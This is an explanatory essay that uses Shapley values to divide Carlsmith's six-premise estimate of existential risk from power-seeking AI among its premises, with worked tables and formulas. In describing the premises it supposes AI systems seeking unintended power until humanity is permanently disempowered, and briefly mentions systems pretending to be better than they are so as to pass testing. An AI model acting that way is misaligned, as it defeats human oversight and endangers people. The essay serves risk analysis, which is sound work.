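# Dividing a multi-premise estimate of AI existential risk among its premises with Shapley values

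## What is a product-of-premises estimate, and what is a Shapley value?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A forecaster can estimate how likely AI is to cause one by naming a number directly, or by writing down a chain of premises that would together amount to such a catastrophe, giving each premise a probability, and multiplying. The best-known estimate of the second type, in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get a risk of about 5% by 2070.

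The Shapley value is a formula that can measure how much each of the six premises contributes to making that product small. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members win something together and then have to split it. Nobody seems to have published a Shapley division of Carlsmith's estimate, so the shares given here are calculated from his published numbers, with enough steps shown for a reader to check them.

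### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capabilities means that they beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the models behind those plans represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would lead to. The fear is that such systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have, and that people will be unable to take it back. All six premises are claims about what happens by 2070.

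| Premise | In plain words | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
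| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.52% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.41% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.14% |

The last figure is the product estimate, the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith rounds it to 5%, and the extra digits are useful only for checking sums.

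Carlsmith argues for some of the six numbers much more than for others. The 65% for Timelines is his forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives Incentives 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for much of what people want from AI. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

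He gives Alignment difficulty 40%. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks unintended power on any input, but a real system only has to behave well on the inputs it will actually meet, and he finds the difficulty of that much harder to judge. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, unless they successfully pretend to be better than they are. He gives High-impact failures 65%. If the earlier premises hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody will want to use, though smaller accidents may have taught them caution by then. He gives Disempowerment 40%, since a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his count) falls very far short of ending human control. He gives Catastrophe 95% but admits he hasn't thought about it very much. Multiplication treats a number backed by many pages of argument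 the same as one backed by hardly any, and so does every method of dividing the product afterwards.

### Why multiplying does not assume independence

Each figure in the third column is a premise probability, meaning the probability of one premise given that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment is therefore the probability that AI takes over if APS systems exist, the incentives and the alignment problem are as bad as he fears, and the systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His overall probability that every premise up to and including Disempowerment is true is much lower, at 5.4%, as shown in the last column.

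People sometimes object that multiplying treats the premises as independent of one another. It would, if the numbers were unconditional. But for any two claims A and B, however closely connected,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and repeating the step gives the six-factor product. Whatever dependence there is goes into the conditional numbers. There is plenty of it here. Carlsmith writes that High-impact failures become a lot more likely once he assumes Incentives and Alignment difficulty. In a three-premise version of the argument, which does not assume strong incentives, he lowers Alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. Together with his 80% for Incentives, those two figures imply only about 15% for Alignment difficulty in a world without strong incentives, because 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%. (All of these are round numbers, so the 15% is rough.)

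So the multiplication is valid, but forecasters may not be able to supply good conditional probabilities. Carlsmith notes that it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true, so a forecaster may treat the premises as less connected than they are. Critics who distrust long chains of premises speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy".

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates the six premises without the conditions. This does no harm in a philosophical critique that disputes the reasons for the premises, but it would make the multiplication incorrect. An unconditional probability for Disempowerment already includes the chance that APS systems never arrive, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the probability of Timelines would count that chance twice.

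Arguments for two of the six premises, Alignment difficulty and the one about power-seeking, appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with a very wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this idea fail to establish a version strong enough for the argument. A reader who agrees with him has to lower the probabilities of both premises for the same reason.

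### Cautions, and the later update

Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low-end and high-end inputs for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. The product varies this much because differences in the six factors compound when multiplied. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%. Two sensible people might give any one of these premises 61% and 86% respectively, and if they differ that way on all six, their conclusions differ by a factor of eight.

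He also has two broader doubts. Visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them thought of, and most of the people he talks to about the subject already worry about it. He says he tried to allow "hazily" for both doubts in the probabilities.

Those doubts mostly suggest that the figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if one of the premises were false. This makes the product a lower bound on the risk from such AI. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes that don't centre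 on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI puts too much power in the hands of the wrong people. The product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right. If they are too high, the true risk could easily be below 5%.

A division among premises can therefore cover only the 5.14%, because the extra point or two comes from scenarios outside the list.

The numbers are also out of date by Carlsmith's own account. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to above 10%, but the note contains no new premise probabilities. A shorter version of the essay, published in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), keeps the six premises and again puts the total above 10%. He does not seem to have published revised probabilities for the six premises.

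Without such a set, nobody can divide the newer total. Suppose Carlsmith had doubled Alignment difficulty, from 40% to 80%, and left the other premises alone. The product would be 10.3%, the same as if he had doubled Disempowerment instead. But the remaining doubt would be largely about whether power-seeking systems could take over in the first case, and largely about whether anyone would build such systems in the second. The April 2021 numbers are useful as a historical example because they are complete, but they don't show what Carlsmith thinks now.

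### The Shapley value

Carlsmith puts the first two premises, Timelines and Incentives, at 65% and 80%, so the product of these two alone is 65% × 80% = 52%. For someone certain of both, the product is 100%. The task is to divide the difference of 48 percentage points between the two premises.

Lowering Timelines first reduces the product by 35 points, from 100% to 65%, and lowering Incentives next reduces it by another 13, to 52%. In the reverse order, lowering Incentives reduces the product by 20 points, from 100% to 80%, and lowering Timelines then reduces it by 28, to 52%.

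| Order of the changes | Fall due to Timelines | Fall due to Incentives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines, then Incentives | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Incentives, then Timelines | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Average | 31.5 | 16.5 | 48 |

Whichever premise changes second lowers the product by less, because the first change has already reduced it. The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging a premise's contribution over every order in which the premises could change from the starting numbers to the estimate. The Shapley value is 31.5 points for Timelines and 16.5 for Incentives. A premise's share is its Shapley value divided by the total change, which gives 66% for Timelines and 34% for Incentives.

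Another calculation gives the same result. On its own, Timelines would lower the product by 35 points and Incentives by 20. These add up to 55, seven more than the actual fall. Either premise could have removed those seven points without the other. The Shapley value splits them evenly, 3.5 each, which leaves 31.5 for Timelines and 16.5 for Incentives.

The "order" in this procedure is the order in which someone changes the numbers, not the order of the premises in the argument. When Incentives changes first, its value is still 80%, the probability assuming Timelines is true, whatever probability Timelines itself has. So averaging over orders never requires anyone to work out the probability of an early premise given a later one. The usual reason for preferring the average to any single order is that no order is special. That reason is weaker here, because Carlsmith's argument has its own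 order. In that order, Timelines accounts for 35 of the 48 points and Incentives for 13.

For any number of premises, Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, gives the formula in a form equivalent to this:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S) − v(S without i)] / C(n − 1, |S| − 1)

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of premise i and n is the number of premises. The sum runs over every set S of premises that includes premise i, and |S| is the number of premises in the set. v(S) is the change in the product when the premises in S have their estimated values and the others keep their starting values. C(n − 1, |S| − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other members of S. In the example, Timelines belongs to two sets, itself alone and the pair, so its value is ½ × 35 + ½ × (48 − 20) = 31.5, as before. With six premises there are 720 possible orders, but each premise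 belongs to only 32 sets, so the sum has 32 terms.

Shapley showed that this is the only formula that satisfies a short list of axioms. Christiansen restates them as four. For premises they come to this:

1. The contributions add up to the total change.
2. Renumbering the premises makes no difference to what each one contributes.
3. A premise that never changes the result, whatever the values of the others, contributes zero.
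4. If the quantity to divide is the sum of two quantities, each premise's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.

The fourth axiom seems reasonable, but it is less intuitive than the other three and less obviously required. Suppose two forecasters use the same premises and the same starting numbers, and someone divides the average of their two product estimates among the premises. The axiom requires each premise's contribution to the average to equal the average of its contributions to the two separate estimates.

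Shapley designed his method for players who are either in a team or out of it. A premise probability can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the standard workaround is to consider only two values for each premise, the starting value and the estimated value. Six premises then have 64 combinations of values, and the division depends only on the 64 resulting products. Christiansen thinks Shapley's own justification has only limited force for functions of this sort, and he needs nine axioms to single out the same averaging formula for them.

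### The two choices: reference point and scale

Before anyone can use the formula, they have to decide what the change starts from and what units to count it in.

The starting numbers are called the reference point. In the example, they were 100% for both premises. They could also be another forecaster's numbers, such as those of a reviewer who gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. In Christiansen's mathematics, the reference point is zero for every input, but a probability of zero would mean that a premise is certainly false, the opposite of the 100% used in the example.

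The choice of starting values can reverse the result. If Carlsmith's estimates stay at 65% for Timelines and 80% for Incentives, but each premise starts from 50% instead of 100%, the product rises from 25% to 52%, leaving 27 percentage points to divide. Timelines adds 7.5 points if it goes first and 12 if it goes second, for an average of 9.75. Incentives adds 15 or 19.5, for an average of 17.25. The shares are now 36% for Timelines and 64% for Incentives, where before they were 66% and 34%. Timelines gets most of the fall from 100% because it is the less probable premise, and for the same reason it gets less of the rise from 50%.

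The scale is the quantity used to measure the change. It can be the probability of the conclusion, the logarithm of that probability (log-probability), the odds, or the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). If P is the probability of the conclusion, the odds for it are P/(1 − P) and the odds against it are (1 − P)/P. For Carlsmith's 5.14%, the odds against are about 18.5 to 1.

Only the conclusion's units affect how the estimate is divided among the premises. One of Christiansen's nine axioms requires the division to stay the same when an input is rewritten in other units without losing information or moving the reference point. A forecaster can therefore write the 80% for Incentives as odds of 4 to 1 and get the same shares. The conclusion's units matter because they determine which movements count as large. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 98% to 99% are both one percentage point. In log-probability,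 the first rise is much larger because it doubles the probability, while the second barely changes it. In odds, the second is much larger because it raises the odds from 49 to 99, while the first raises them by only about 0.01.

The four axioms don't determine which reference point or scale to use, because the Shapley value satisfies all four whichever are chosen, as long as the change being divided is finite.

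## What does it mean to leave a premise out?

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six factors, and each needs a value, so a premise can't simply be absent the way a player can be in one of Shapley's games. Leaving a premise out means replacing its probability with another number, and the choice of number determines the size of the change to be divided among the premises.

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty when they began using Shapley values to explain the outputs of predictive models. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, age and debts to predict whether he will repay a loan. To find out how much his income contributed, someone has to run the model without it, but the model needs a value for every input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the rule for handling missing inputs is often the most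 consequential choice in the procedure. The simplest rule is to replace the missing input with a fixed reference value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this method Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The three obvious reference values for a premise are 0%, 100% and 50%.

### Starting from 0%: every premise gets the same

If leaving a premise out means treating it as false, the product is zero until all six premises are included. The last premise added therefore raises the product from 0% to 5.14%, and the earlier ones add nothing. Each premise comes last in 120 of the 720 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 5.14 × 120/720 = 0.86 percentage points, one sixth of the total.

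Game theorists call this a unanimity game. Wilson defines it in a set of slides as a game where a group is worth 1 if it contains every member of some chosen set and 0 otherwise, so each member of that set has a veto. Carlsmith's premises form the same game, except that the full set is worth 5.14 points instead of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi give a smaller example, the product of three inputs that each have a baseline of 0 and a value of 1, where each input has a Shapley value of one third.

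The probabilities have no effect on these shares. If Carlsmith doubled Disempowerment from 40% to 80%, the total would double to 10.28%, and so would every premise's contribution, including that of Timelines. If he added a seventh premise that was certain to be true, such as 2 + 2 = 4, it would get one seventh of the total.

Equal shares reflect only that each premise is necessary for the narrow conclusion that all six hold. Carlsmith writes that he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more premises were false, which leaves room for some worry. For the broader risk, a set with a premise missing would have a small positive value instead of zero, and the shares could then differ. But he gives only a rough percentage point or two for all such cases together, which isn't enough to calculate those shares.

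### Starting from 100%: low premises get the most

Now suppose that leaving a premise out means taking it for granted. With every premise left out, the product is 100%, and the Shapley values divide the fall of 94.86 percentage points from there to 5.14%. Deleting a factor from the multiplication gives the same result, because it is the same as multiplying by 1.

Including Disempowerment, at 40%, reduces any product of the other premises by 60%, while Catastrophe, at 95%, reduces it by only 5%. Less probable premises therefore get larger shares. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment get the largest, followed by Timelines and High-impact failures, then Incentives, then Catastrophe. The premise that 2 + 2 = 4 gets a share of zero because including it doesn't change the product.

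Raising the premises' probabilities from Carlsmith's numbers to 100% gives the same Shapley values as lowering them from 100% to his numbers, except with the opposite sign. Raising them one at a time undoes the same changes in reverse order, and the reverse of each of the 720 possible orders is also one of the 720.

### Starting from 50%: the ranking turns round

A third option is to set a missing premise to 50%, to represent having no opinion about it. Six premises at 50% multiply to 1.56%, so Carlsmith's estimate is now a rise of 3.58 percentage points from the reference point. A premise's ratio is its probability in the estimate divided by its probability at the reference point. A ratio above 1 raises the product, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

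| Premise | Estimate | Ratio to 50% | Shapley value, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 1.3 | +0.82 |
| Incentives | 80% | 1.6 | +1.45 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.8 | −0.73 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 1.3 | +0.82 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.8 | −0.73 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 1.9 | +1.95 |
| All six | 5.14% | 3.29 | +3.58 |

Catastrophe, for example, adds 1.41 points if it changes first and 2.43 if it changes last, and the average over all orders is 1.95. Its share is 54%, the largest of the six. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each have a share of minus 21%, so the other four shares add up to 141%. As in the earlier example with two premises, the ranking is exactly the reverse of the one that starts from 100%, so Catastrophe, which Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about very much, moves from last to first.

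This has little to do with 50% in particular. Whenever all six premises start from the same value, a more probable premise raises the product more than a less probable one does, or lowers it less. It therefore gets a larger share of the total change if the product rises overall, and a smaller share if the product falls. The product rises from any starting value between zero and about 61%, and falls from any higher one, because six premises at 61% multiply to roughly Carlsmith's 5.14%.

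The shares become absurd when the total change in the product is small. If every premise starts from 60%, the product rises by only 0.47 percentage points, but Catastrophe contributes 2.36 points, a share of about 500%. The negative shares of Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment mostly cancel this.

The case for starting each premise at 50% is that it seems neutral. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which argues for a neutral starting point in neural networks, objects to one rival proposal partly because it doesn't let the user choose a reference value for the model's output. The same objection applies to putting every premise at 50%. Someone with no opinion about any of the six premises, in this sense, is about 98% confident that the conclusion is false. To be at 50% on the conclusion, with equal numbers throughout, they would have to start each premise at 89%. This would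 reverse the ranking that 50% gives, and the low premises would again get the most.

The result also depends on the number of premises. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, the probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.55%. Having "no opinion" on three premises, at 50% each, gives 12.5%. His estimate is therefore above the "no opinion" figure with six premises but below it with three, even though the conclusion is nearly the same. This seems a serious defect to methodically minded readers, and it is hard to see a good reply.

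The meaning of a zero share also depends on the starting value. If premises start from 100%, a premise gets zero when the forecaster is certain of it, but if they start from 50%, it gets zero when its probability is 50%, even though multiplying by it halves the estimate. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that what it means for an input to have no importance under Shapley values depends entirely on the function that assigns values to the sets.

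### Replacing a number is different from learning that a premise is true

Setting Disempowerment to 100% means supposing that AI would be certain to take over if all the earlier premises were true. This is much weaker than supposing that AI has taken over, because the earlier premises remain as uncertain as before. The product rises from 5.14% to 12.8%.

Someone who learned that disempowerment had happened in the way the argument describes would also know that all the earlier premises were true. Only Catastrophe would still be in doubt, so the probability of the conclusion would be 95%.

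| Premise | Product if its number becomes 100% | Probability of the conclusion on learning that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 12.8% | 24.7% |
| High-impact failures | 7.9% | 38% |
| Disempowerment | 12.8% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 5.4% | 100% |

The two columns agree only for Timelines, which has no premises before it. Carlsmith notes that his figure would rise given the development of sufficiently advanced systems, and on his numbers it would rise to about 7.9%. After that, the right-hand column increases with every row, because learning that a premise is true includes learning that all the earlier ones are true. The left-hand column depends only on the premise's original probability.

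A Shapley division can use either type of change, with very different results. Suppose that learning any premise means learning all the earlier ones too. The probability of the conclusion then rises in steps from 5.14% through the six figures in the right-hand column to 100%. The Shapley value splits each step equally among the premises that would raise the probability at least to the top of that step. All six premises share the first step, of 2.8 points. Disempowerment and Catastrophe share the step from 38% to 95%, which gives them 28.5 points each, and the last 5 points go to Catastrophe alone. In total, Catastrophe gets 42.5 of the 94.86 points, Disempowerment 37.5 and Timelines about 0.5.

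So Catastrophe has the largest share, even though it lowers the product least. If Carlsmith put it at 100%, it would have no effect on the product, but it would still tie with Disempowerment for the largest share, at 39.5 points each. Catastrophe gets this credit because it is the last premise, and if it is true, all the earlier ones must be true as well.

### The same dispute in machine learning

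Researchers who explain predictive models have had almost the same debate about what it means to leave out an input. They usually average the model's output over possible values of that input. The marginal approach draws those values from the data without regard to the remaining inputs, while the conditional approach uses only values that fit them. For a 17-year-old applicant whose age stays in, the marginal approach might fill in a mortgage and three children, while the conditional approach would fill in the circumstances of other 17-year-olds. The two approaches agree when the inputs are independent.

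Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal approach. In their simplest example, a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data, and it outputs the first and ignores the second. The marginal approach gives the ignored input no credit. The conditional approach gives it half, because knowing it reveals the other input. In the same way, Catastrophe still gets 39.5 points when it is certain.

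A feature of the world is distinct from the number that someone enters into a program to represent it. Changing the number shows how the program's output responds, and it needn't correspond to any change outside the computer. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with 100%, for example, changes one factor in a multiplication but doesn't change humanity's situation.

A conditional share is useful, however, when the goal is to learn about the world. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that some researchers want an explanation to credit an input that matters only because it gives information about the other inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that whether to use a conditional share depends on the application, and supports this with two experiments.

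In the first experiment, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's most important inputs to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when marginal Shapley values were used to pick the inputs than when conditional values were. In the second, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional values identified more of the 40, partly because the type of model they used tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, and conditional values spread the credit back over the group.

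Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional approach in effect treats every correlation as causation in both directions, and that people should avoid it when inputs are correlated. He takes seriously the standard objection to the marginal approach, that it feeds the model impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence, but he considers this a practical problem that better data or better models can partly fix.

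Replacing numbers is the right choice for dividing Carlsmith's product, because the goal is to explain how a particular multiplication gives 5.14%. The objection about impossible cases is also weaker here than it is for borrowers and drivers. Any six numbers between 0% and 100% make a coherent set of conditional probabilities, so no replacement produces a contradiction. But a replacement can produce a set of numbers that would be odd for one person to hold. Someone certain that AI would take over after a trillion dollars of damage probably thinks such systems are very capable, and might therefore also give a higher number for High-impact failures. The calculation changes one number and holds the others fixed, whereas people who change their minds about one premise often revise their numbers for others too.

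### Is any reference point privileged?

Janzing and colleagues write that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying an alternative value for the input. The literature on predictive models has no general answer for what that value should be. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the result fundamentally. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favors the model's average output over its output for a single reference case, which can be arbitrary. Averaging works for a model that predicts salaries because there is a population of people with salaries, but there is no population of arguments about AI from which to take an average probability for Disempowerment.

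Premises have one advantage over salaries and blood pressures, because 0% always means certainly false and 100% always means certainly true. No probability in between is as natural a value to use for a premise that has been left out. Setting left-out premises to 0% gives every premise an equal share whatever the forecaster believes, so of the two, only 100% produces shares that reflect the forecast.

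Setting an omitted premise to 100% has other advantages. No premise can raise a product that starts from 100%, so no share can be negative or above 100%. A premise that nobody doubts gets a share of zero. The starting product is also 100% however many premises the argument has. If each premise starts from 50% instead, merging a few premises raises the starting product, which can turn a rise to the final estimate into a fall. The following sections therefore calculate shares from a start of 100%, except where they compare two forecasters.

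The best objection to starting from 100% on every premise is that hardly anybody starts there. Someone who did would be certain that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, so the fall from 100% to 5.14% explains only why Carlsmith is less than certain. Many readers will find 5% alarmingly high and want to know why it isn't lower. Shares that start from 100% show where his doubts are, but explaining his worry to these readers requires a lower starting point, and that starting point needs a source.

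The reference value for a premise can come from another person's estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the reference to suit whoever will use the explanation. A rejected loan applicant can finish high school but can't change his age, so the reference case should have his actual age, and none of the rejection is then attributed to it. Similarly, two forecasters can use their shared values for the premises they agree on. If a critic accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except Disempowerment, and puts that at 80%, the critic's product is 10.3%, and the whole difference between the two estimates is attributed to Disempowerment.

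A contrast of this kind is between two real people's estimates and answers a question that somebody actually has. It is the better choice whenever the other person has published a full set of numbers for the same premises. If there are several such people and no reason to pick one, Sundararajan and Najmi's fallback is to draw the reference at random from a distribution and average the results. For premises, that would mean averaging over a panel of forecasters, so the answer would depend on who is on the panel.

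## What are the shares on the probability scale?

With every premise starting at 100%, Carlsmith's numbers lower the product by 94.86 percentage points, to 5.14%. On the probability scale, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment each account for 28.0 of those points, and together they account for 59% of the fall. Timelines and High-impact failures account for 14.6 points each, Incentives for 7.9 and Catastrophe for 1.9.

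A spreadsheet can calculate these figures by going through all 720 orders. A short formula gives the same figures and also shows why they come out as they do.

### From 720 orders to one integral

The doubt about premise i is 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the premise's probability. The doubt is 60% for Alignment difficulty and 5% for Catastrophe. Changing premise i from 100% to pᵢ reduces the product by a fraction 1 − pᵢ of its current value. If Alignment difficulty changes first, the product falls by 60% of 100%, or 60 points. If Timelines and Incentives have already changed, the product is 52%, and it falls by 60% of that, or 31.2 points. The Shapley value of Alignment difficulty is therefore 60% of the average product just before that premise changes, taken over all orders.

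Suppose that each premise changes at a random moment between time 0 and time 1, chosen independently of the others. All 720 orders are then equally likely, so averaging over the random moments is the same as averaging over the orders. If premise i changes at time t, each other premise has already changed with probability t. At t = 0.25, for example, Incentives has one chance in four of being at 80% and three in four of still being at 100%, so on average it multiplies the product by 95%. In general, premise j multiplies it on average by 1 − t(1 − pⱼ). Because the moments are independent, the average product is the product of these averages. The last step is to average over every possible t, which is what an integral from 0 to 1 does:

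φᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} [1 − t(1 − pⱼ)] dt

The argument takes the random moments to be independent, but they serve only to shuffle the orders, so the premises themselves can depend on each other to any degree.

The general idea comes from *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972), which lets players join a group with some probability, whereas Shapley had them either in or out. For the six premises, the extended function is the product of the terms 1 − xⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where xⱼ is the probability that premise j has changed. Owen proved that a player's Shapley value is the integral of the function's rate of change in that player's probability, taken along the line where all the probabilities equal t. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, apply this theorem to a network of devices that each participate independently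 with their own probability. They get the same formula as above, with the participation probabilities in place of the doubts.

Game theorists call this type of game a product game. Most of the recent interest in product games comes from machine learning, where the number of factors can be very large. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same integral to divide the output of a survival model among 396,065 inputs, which took about five minutes on a graphics processor. The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in t, so a weighted average of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. The number of points needed is half the number of factors, rounded up, so six premises need three points.

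### Alignment difficulty, worked through

The doubts about the other five premises are 35%, 20%, 35%, 60% and 5%. The expression to integrate is therefore

(1 − 0.35t)² × (1 − 0.2t) × (1 − 0.6t) × (1 − 0.05t)

which multiplies out, with the last few coefficients rounded, to

1 − 1.55t + 0.8775t² − 0.2221t³ + 0.0238t⁴ − 0.0007t⁵

Integrating from 0 to 1 divides the six coefficients by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn:

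1 − 0.775 + 0.2925 − 0.05553 + 0.00476 − 0.00012 = 0.46661

Multiplying 0.4666 by the doubt of 0.6 gives 0.280, or 28.0 points. The three-point method gives 0.4666 as well. The expression equals 0.8361, 0.4181 and 0.1747 at t = 0.1127, 0.5 and 0.8873, and the weights are 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18.

Readers can also check the result by counting, without integrals. In a random order, Alignment difficulty is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three, four or five premises ahead of it. The table gives the average product in each case, over every set of premises that could be ahead.

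| Premises already changed | Average product | Points lost to Alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 41.4 |
| 2 | 46.8% | 28.1 |
| 3 | 31.1% | 18.7 |
| 4 | 20.2% | 12.1 |
| 5 | 12.8% | 7.7 |
| Average | 46.7% | 28.0 |

The 28.0 is an average of very different numbers. Alignment difficulty lowers the product by eight times as many points when it changes first as when it changes last.

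### The ranking is the ranking of the doubts

Repeating the calculation for each premise gives the full division. (The entries are rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly.)

| Premise | Doubt | Shapley value, in points | Share | Doubt divided by the sum of the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 28.0 | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Disempowerment | 60% | 28.0 | 29.5% | 27.9% |
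| Timelines | 35% | 14.6 | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| High-impact failures | 35% | 14.6 | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Incentives | 20% | 7.9 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 1.9 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| All six | 215% | 94.86 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is a crude shortcut that ignores the order of the premises, and it comes within two percentage points of the Shapley share for every premise. The Shapley shares are a little more spread out. A premise with a large doubt gets a larger share than the shortcut gives it, because the average product that it reduces leaves out its own small factor.

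Less probable premises get larger shares from this reference point. Wei and Wei show that the difference between two Shapley values in such a game equals the difference between the two doubts multiplied by an always-positive integral over the remaining premises. Alignment difficulty and Timelines differ by 25 points in doubt, and the integral is 0.537, so their shares differ by 13.4 points (28.0 versus 14.6). Two premises with the same probability therefore always get equal shares.

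The formula also makes a premise's Shapley value exactly proportional to the doubt about that premise, if the other premises' probabilities are held fixed. If Carlsmith had put Incentives at 60% instead of 80%, the doubt about it would have doubled from 20% to 40%, and its Shapley value would have risen from 7.9 points to 15.7.

This proportionality can replace the least intuitive of Shapley's axioms, the one about adding two quantities together. The result applies to the probability game, which Hou, Xu and colleagues introduced in *The Shapley value for the probability game*. Players aim at a target, each with their own chance of hitting it, and the group succeeds if at least one of them does. Six premises fit the same mathematics if a false premise counts as a hit, since one false premise makes the combined claim false. Dehez (2023), in *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint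 actions*, reports that in these games the Shapley value is the only division with three properties: the amounts add up to the total, equal probabilities get equal amounts, and each amount is proportional to the player's own probability of a hit.

When an argument has a natural order, the requirement that premises with equal probabilities get equal amounts is the one open to question. A simpler division has the other two properties but not this one.

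### Which premise is the first to be false?

The first-failure division gives each premise the probability that it is the first false one in Carlsmith's order. This probability is the running product of the earlier premises' probabilities multiplied by the doubt about the premise itself.

| First false premise | Calculation | Probability | What happens by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | 35.0% | Nobody can affordably build APS systems |
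| Incentives | 65% × 20% | 13.0% | People could build them but have no strong reason to |
| Alignment difficulty | 52% × 60% | 31.2% | Safe APS systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive |
| High-impact failures | 20.8% × 35% | 7.3% | Safe systems are much harder to build, but unsafe ones don't do a trillion dollars of damage |
| Disempowerment | 13.52% × 60% | 8.1% | They do the damage, but humanity doesn't permanently lose power |
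| Catastrophe | 5.41% × 5% | 0.3% | Humanity loses power for good, but this isn't an existential catastrophe |

The six probabilities add up to the same 94.86%, the probability that at least one premise is false. This calculation doesn't require the premises to be independent either, because each row uses a conditional probability exactly as he stated it.

Each row describes a possible world, and Carlsmith discusses most of them. If Incentives is the first premise to fail, AI systems still play a key role in the economy, but almost none of them are APS systems. In the High-impact failures row, smaller accidents may have frightened people into responding adequately, or the dangerous systems may be too limited to do much harm. In the Disempowerment row, AI systems might steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale before humans contain them. Carlsmith expects that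 such incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps coordinated bans, and he cites the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents as a partial precedent. The last row covers cases where AI systems take over but create a good future, perhaps because their aims partly match ours.

Timelines has the largest share in the first-failure division, with 37% of the total. Timelines and High-impact failures are both at 65%, and the Shapley value gives them 14.6 points each, but the first-failure division gives them 35.0 and 7.3. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment are both at 40%, and their shares change from 28.0 points each to 31.2 and 8.1. The differences within each pair are due entirely to the order of the premises. The running product before Disempowerment is only 13.52%, so a 60% chance that this premise is false removes only 8.1 points.

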